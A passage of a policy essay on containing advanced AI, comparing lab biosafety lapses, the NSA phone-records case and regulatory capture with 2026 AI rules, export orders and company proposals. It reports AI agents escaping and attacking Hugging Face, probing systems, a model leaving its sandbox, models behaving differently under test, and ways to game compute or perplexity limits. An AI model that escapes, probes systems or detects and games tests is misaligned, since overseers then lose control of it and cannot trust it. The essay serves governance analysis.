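Two discoveries in 2014 show how long a failure can go unnoticed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally mixed a deadly strain of bird flu into a mild one and sent the sample to another laboratory, which found the mistake. Separately, staff found boxes of vials in an unsecured storage room near Washington. Some contained smallpox, and the labels were dated between 1946 and 1964. A forgotten hard drive holding a model's weights would be even easier to overlook than those boxes.

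Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, 69 per cent of which involved procedural errors by staff. Small lapses can have very large effects. In the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, expired disinfectant let *Brucella* bacteria into the air, and by November 2020 the authorities had recorded 10,528 cases of disease.

Canada publishes some of the best data on laboratory accident rates because its law requires licensed laboratories to report accidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) lists 928 reports from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences for that year. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures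 to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.6 per cent of the 1,058 people affected by accidents between 2016 and 2024 did not develop an infection.

That leaves about 36 infections in nine years, or four a year. The 2024 figures imply roughly 1,050 licences, so the chance of an infection is about 4 in 1,000 per licence per year. This is about 2,000 times the earlier target of 2 in a million for an AGI container. The comparison is rough, because one licence can cover several laboratories and most laboratories handle milder germs under lighter rules. But only a very large correction would close the gap.

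Most other countries can't produce a rate. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that every existing list of accidents is incomplete, partly because the sources rely on laboratories to report themselves. The number of laboratories is also uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues found counts of 43, 69 and 110 for the world's highest-security laboratories, though the definitions and dates differ. An authority can't calculate how often containment fails without knowing how many facilities there are.

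### An intelligence agency that broke its own rules

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001. From May 2006 it did so under secret orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The orders covered the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls handled by large telephone companies, but not what people said.

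The court allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers that they had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. In January 2009, government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule since the beginning. Every day the agency compared new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or 11 per cent, met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard "has never functioned effectively".

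The court had missed this for more than two and a half years because it heard only from the government and relied on the NSA's inaccurate description of its own system. The NSA explained the error by saying that no single person had fully understood the system. The agency broke its rules on a large scale mostly through confusion, rather than through the bad leaders whom people usually imagine when they fear a tyrannical containment authority.

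Walton made the NSA ask for the court's permission before each search, and lifted the restriction that September. The agency also installed software that blocked searches for unapproved numbers, a small example of the built-in guarantees that Nielsen wants from surveillance systems. But the collection continued in secret. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, newspapers published one of the court's orders, which the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

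The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, then examined the programme and reported in January 2014 that it could find no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. In June Congress replaced it with a narrower system in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA had to ask for specific ones. The NSA still received some records that it had no right to hold, and in 2018 it deleted three years of records as a result.

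Nine years passed between the first court order authorizing bulk collection and the law that ended it. The correction required a leaker, newspapers free to print the documents, a court willing to rule against the government and a legislature able to change the law, all of them outside the NSA. A world authority would have no such outside checks unless its founders created them. Snowden also had to flee to a country beyond American reach, and if the authority's reach were global, a leaker would have no such country to flee to.

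### Regulators and the firms they regulate

*A Narrow Path* leaves much of the enforcement to national regulators, which would be independent of politicians and able to close projects or dissolve companies. But China's regulators answer to the Communist Party, and the agencies that enforce the country's existing AI rules do so selectively and in bursts. Such a regulator might be strict while the leadership wanted strictness, then overlook an under-reported training run or a rigged test when a company became important to national plans.

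Beijing also depends on local officials, whose careers benefit from growth and prestigious companies. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province with a leading AI company might delay inspections or help write a reassuring safety report.

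The companies could also get around a compute threshold. A developer could use grey-market chips to train several models, each below the limit, and then combine them. Or it could let a finished model use more computation on each answer, which improves the results without adding to the total used in training.

Finally, the national government could decide to leave an agreement. China has had reason to respect one while it needed foreign chips, but it has less to lose by leaving as it learns to make its own.

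These problems have partial remedies. China's civil nuclear regulators also sit within Party-led ministries, yet they are technically competent and work with the IAEA. This suggests that a treaty should require competence and outside verification where it can't secure independence. The Party could also use its existing committees inside companies to monitor them, which would help with disobedient firms and provinces. But this would worsen the lack of independence, because the Party would then control both the companies and the people who check on them.

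The same happens outside China. American law lets Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Regulators delegate such work because the companies employ most of the experts, as they also do in AI.

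American firms can resist foreign inspectors too. When Russian experts came to visit two Pfizer sites in 1994 under the agreement on biological weapons, the company feared for its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. David Kelly wrote that the episode alarmed the whole American drug industry. Rissanen also cites diplomats who said the United States had left some of its secret biodefence research out of its annual declarations under the convention.

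In Europe, Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. American regulators, helped by university researchers, exposed this in 2015 after European authorities had failed to. The German state of Lower Saxony, which owns a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares, had a direct stake in the company's success. Some AI models already behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and a developer under commercial pressure might not try very hard to prevent this.

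Other governments also abandon rules that become inconvenient. France and Germany broke the euro area's limit on budget deficits in the early 2000s, and in November 2003 EU finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure against them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. On this record, Chinese negotiators have as much reason to plan for an American withdrawal as American negotiators have to plan for a Chinese one.

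An outside authority could deal with some of the four problems more easily than others. Foreign inspectors can bypass a weak regulator or a protective province if the national government lets them in, and better tests can catch some of the gaming. If a great power decides to leave, only the other governments can do much about it.

### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear inspectors have physical advantages that AI inspectors would lack. Enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a test site and traced it to contamination in a workshop. Nuclear accounting also works because a stolen kilogram of material is missing from the inventory, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

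Chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them, but the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. In this respect AI resembles biology, where a fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax. Inspections have a much worse record in biology than in the nuclear field.

Pathogens copy themselves, as an escaped AI might, but they don't plan. The virus at Pirbright escaped through a cracked pipe by chance, whereas OpenAI's agents spent weeks in 2026 probing for weaknesses. Doctors could stop the SARS outbreaks of 2003 and 2004 by isolating patients because the virus couldn't plan a way around them. On the other hand, an AI can't escape through waste water or by infecting its operators. Laboratory accident rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often AGI containment would fail, though they are good evidence of how people behave after years of routine work with something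 dangerous.

The NSA case is closest to an authority that watches people, and is a weaker guide to one that tracks only chips and electricity.

The largest difference may be political, because a containment authority would have to begin with the United States and China, while the IAEA began with countries that had few or no nuclear facilities. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that the IAEA's model applies mostly to regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted equally invasive inspections. They also know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States still had nuclear weapons when Nixon gave up biological ones. Secrecy also makes agreement harder, because a state can let inspectors count its bombs without weakening them,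 but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once others know what it is.

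## What governments and companies have agreed to so far

The great powers' actions on AI up to December 2026 give little sign that they will soon accept the inspections permanent containment would need. The mildest measures so far require developers to report an escape. Others require them to secure the environments where they train and test models, or give officials a chance to examine a model before release. Permanent containment is stricter than any of these because it forbids release altogether. No government had adopted such a rule by early December 2026, although one got a company to switch off two leading models worldwide within about a day.

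### Reporting escapes and securing tests

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, companies with the most advanced general models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025, the EU's AI Office published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies following the Code are obeying the Act.

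The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets out the Code's safety rules, classifies both the escape of a model's weights and their theft by an outsider as serious incidents. The company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is also five days for cyberattacks, but two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

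Those deadlines run from discovery, so they do nothing about slow detection. OpenAI established its models' role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026. A five-day rule would have given it until 25 July, two weeks after the attack began, to tell a regulator. It told the public on 21 July. It is less clear whether the rule would have required a report in late May, when a team first noticed agents on the internet, because the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, according to *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

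Smaller escapes may not count. The model that sent queries to a public chatbot in September left its environment without permission, but it probably fell outside these categories because it moved no weights and attacked nobody. The Code does list near misses as a reason for a company to revise the safety report it files on a model.

The Code comes close to specifying a container for tests. It lists AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Companies have to run their models in sandboxes (isolated software environments), limit who can access the weights, and keep a register of every device that stores the weights of unreleased models.

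But the Code's duties to guard a model's weights last only until the company deletes them or makes them "publicly available for download". A company can therefore lawfully end these duties by publishing the weights, which would also end permanent containment. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. If open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025, the duty to guard a leading model could lapse in less than a year.

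A company that signs the Code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and loss of control is one of four risks it must always consider. If the risks are too high, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. However, the company writes and applies the criteria itself. Nobody in government has to approve the release, and the AI Office may not receive the company's report until the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. Under the Act, the Commission can ask a company to withdraw a particular model, but this doesn't prevent the company from releasing another.

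The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office had enough people. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI development. They had written the rules for 5 to 15 companies, but the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations might cover hundreds of models within a few years. A worldwide containment authority would have far more to monitor than the AI Office does.

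California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. But the theft or escape of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The July attack hurt nobody, though it might still have qualified under a clause covering models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

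Even these modest state rules face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order intended to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI regulation. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge the order. In June 2026 another law firm, Pillsbury, reported on a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Early access for the American government

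Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how good its Mythos model was at hacking. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, then privately signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cybersecurity ability. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence.

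The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three gaps in voluntary access: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become targets. A containment authority would have the same problem on a larger scale, since it would need details of every model in the world.

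The framework also starts too late to deal with escapes like those of 2026. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a developer could follow the framework without mentioning such a model.

The US government wants to use these systems as well as examine them. In a memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and required that the systems be reliable and controllable. These terms are compatible with strict security but not with permanent containment.

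### The forced withdrawal of two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 12 June 2026).

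The department issued the order under export law. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export, and calls it the first used against a commercial AI model. Under American law, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country can also count as an export, which is why the order applied to foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices.

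This kind of order is poorly suited to permanent containment because it restricts who may use a model based on their nationality. An American company with only American users might have been able to keep its model running. The models became unavailable worldwide because Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from the rest. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way for users to bypass Fable's safeguards, and the order was not a response to a model escaping.

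The case is still the best evidence so far of how fast a national authority can act. Commerce issued the order three days after the launch, and the company complied within about a day. OpenAI took ten days after its own alarm to shut down the last of the models related to the July attack. But the company obeyed Commerce, controlled the machines running the models, and knew which models to turn off. Commerce would have none of these advantages with a secret project. Under a policy of never releasing AGI, the order would also have had to come before the launch.

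Open-weight models are harder for any government to control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on them, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. American constitutional law may also limit regulation. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Courts have not settled whether weights are a form of speech, but Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

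The government acted quickly but disclosed little. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. If that is right, the order removed two products without removing the ability that worried the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it because the government has not published its evidence.

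Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce had already let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos by then. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls. Both sides accepted this, but it was a private agreement with one company and gave other developers no rule to follow.

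On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6, limited to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the government was now choosing who got early access, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

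Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) noted that the secrecy left it unclear which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems fair, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best product for 18 days would find it hard to treat the next request as optional.

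Conner had made a fuller case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump. The article accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that nobody could tell whether it was legitimate. Under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other, or hold back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

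Suspicion of this kind arose immediately because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company was a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the order was meant to hurt the company. No published evidence settles the matter. Still, the episode shows how secrecy can damage even an honest enforcer, since people who can't see its reasons will guess at them. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Conner would add disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

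The order may also have made a single world authority harder to achieve. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. If more countries had their own advanced models, the authority would have more contained systems to monitor, and more governments would have something to lose from a ban on release.

### Statements between governments

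The United States and China would have to lead any worldwide regime, and in autumn 2026 they began to discuss one part of it. Axios reported that after a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

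Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Such an agreement would still allow both governments to release an AGI to the public, or to use one in their armies as long as a person took part in the decisions. The incident channel is more useful for containment because the governments could respond sooner if they warned each other about an escape. However, neither has published a rule on what it must report.

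Smaller groups have made more written commitments. On 9 November, six countries including France and Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, did not sign it, and neither did Google and Meta, which are among the largest developers.

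On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight within a year. He can't oblige any state to do so. If governments took the full year, they would have a framework in November 2027, and would still have to hire inspectors and persuade national parliaments.

The table sets these measures on the scale from reporting to a ban on release.

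| Measure | What it binds anyone to do | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories report escapes of weights within five days, isolate models, and hold back a model they judge too risky | Reporting and securing tests |
| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days; the largest publish safety plans | Mainly reporting |
| US framework of June 2026 | Nothing formally; developers may offer early access for up to 30 days | Government testing before release |
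| Commerce Department order | Anthropic had to cut off all foreign users for 18 days | Temporary withdrawal |
| US–China statements | Nothing in a published text | At most, reporting |
| Paris Call | A pledge to share alerts and allow some outside tests | Reporting and testing |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Nothing | None yet |

Governments have gone furthest with rules that still let companies sell their models afterwards. The Commerce order was the strongest measure but also the shortest, lasting 18 days, which both sides spent negotiating how to end it. Mandatory reporting and secure testing therefore look politically possible in the next few years. A permanent ban on release would reverse what governments have been trying to do, which is to make advanced AI safe enough to use.

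### What the companies will accept

Companies earn money from AI by letting people use it, and they resist even short delays. Sam Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the standard it had used against Fable to everyone, it would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. Anthropic also said that keeping customers' data for 30 days, which helps it catch misuse, hurts its business with those customers. A rule that kept AGI from customers altogether would cost companies far more.

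Companies are already releasing AI widely through commercial contracts. Anthropic, for example, has announced a partnership under which the Indian firm TCS will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products with it for banks and hospitals. Each such agreement adds another organisation that would lobby against a recall.

Yet some of the same companies have begun asking for limits on what they build. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both favored slowing AI down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare agreement between major developers at a time when other forces were pushing for speed. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

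Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with a proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want the leading developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be "beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they think every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

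This is a striking position for the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier, but it is far from permanent containment. The limits would apply to a system's capabilities, and a company could release any system below them. They would also loosen as people grew more confident in the safeguards and as human abilities increased. The proposal binds nobody until other companies agree to it.

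Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) explains as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive pieces, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would forbid developers to go below an agreed value on an agreed set of texts.

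Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would apply to the trained model, so it would not need tightening just because someone found a way to train with less compute. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop when they approach the limit.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. The measure would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. This kind of training can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

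The last objection is serious for containment, because training had already rewarded some of OpenAI's agents for probing systems they had no reason to access. A limit that encouraged more training of that kind could produce models that score lower on capability but are more likely to escape. The exchange shows two rivals discussing a common measure and sharing figures, which any agreement would need, but they were still arguing about what to measure, and nobody had proposed a number.

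### Public opinion and calls for a ban

Americans say they want stricter AI rules than they have. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, 58 per cent of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules.

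In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes people who would accept a safe system and people who would accept none, and only the second group clearly agrees that such AI should never be released.

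None of the three surveys asked whether people would give up the AI they already use, or whether they would let an international authority inspect their country's companies. Support might be much lower if they had. But all three came before the escapes of 2026, and Conner says public distrust of AI is increasing, often in the form of anger at data centres.

Campaigners have turned this unease into demands on governments. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its early signers ranged from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. At first this would be stricter than permanent containment,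 because nobody could build the system even inside a container. It would become looser once both conditions were met, because people could then build the system and let it out.

A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Its examples included autonomous self-replication. In early December 2026, governments had no such agreement, and Guterres had just asked them for a framework by late 2027.
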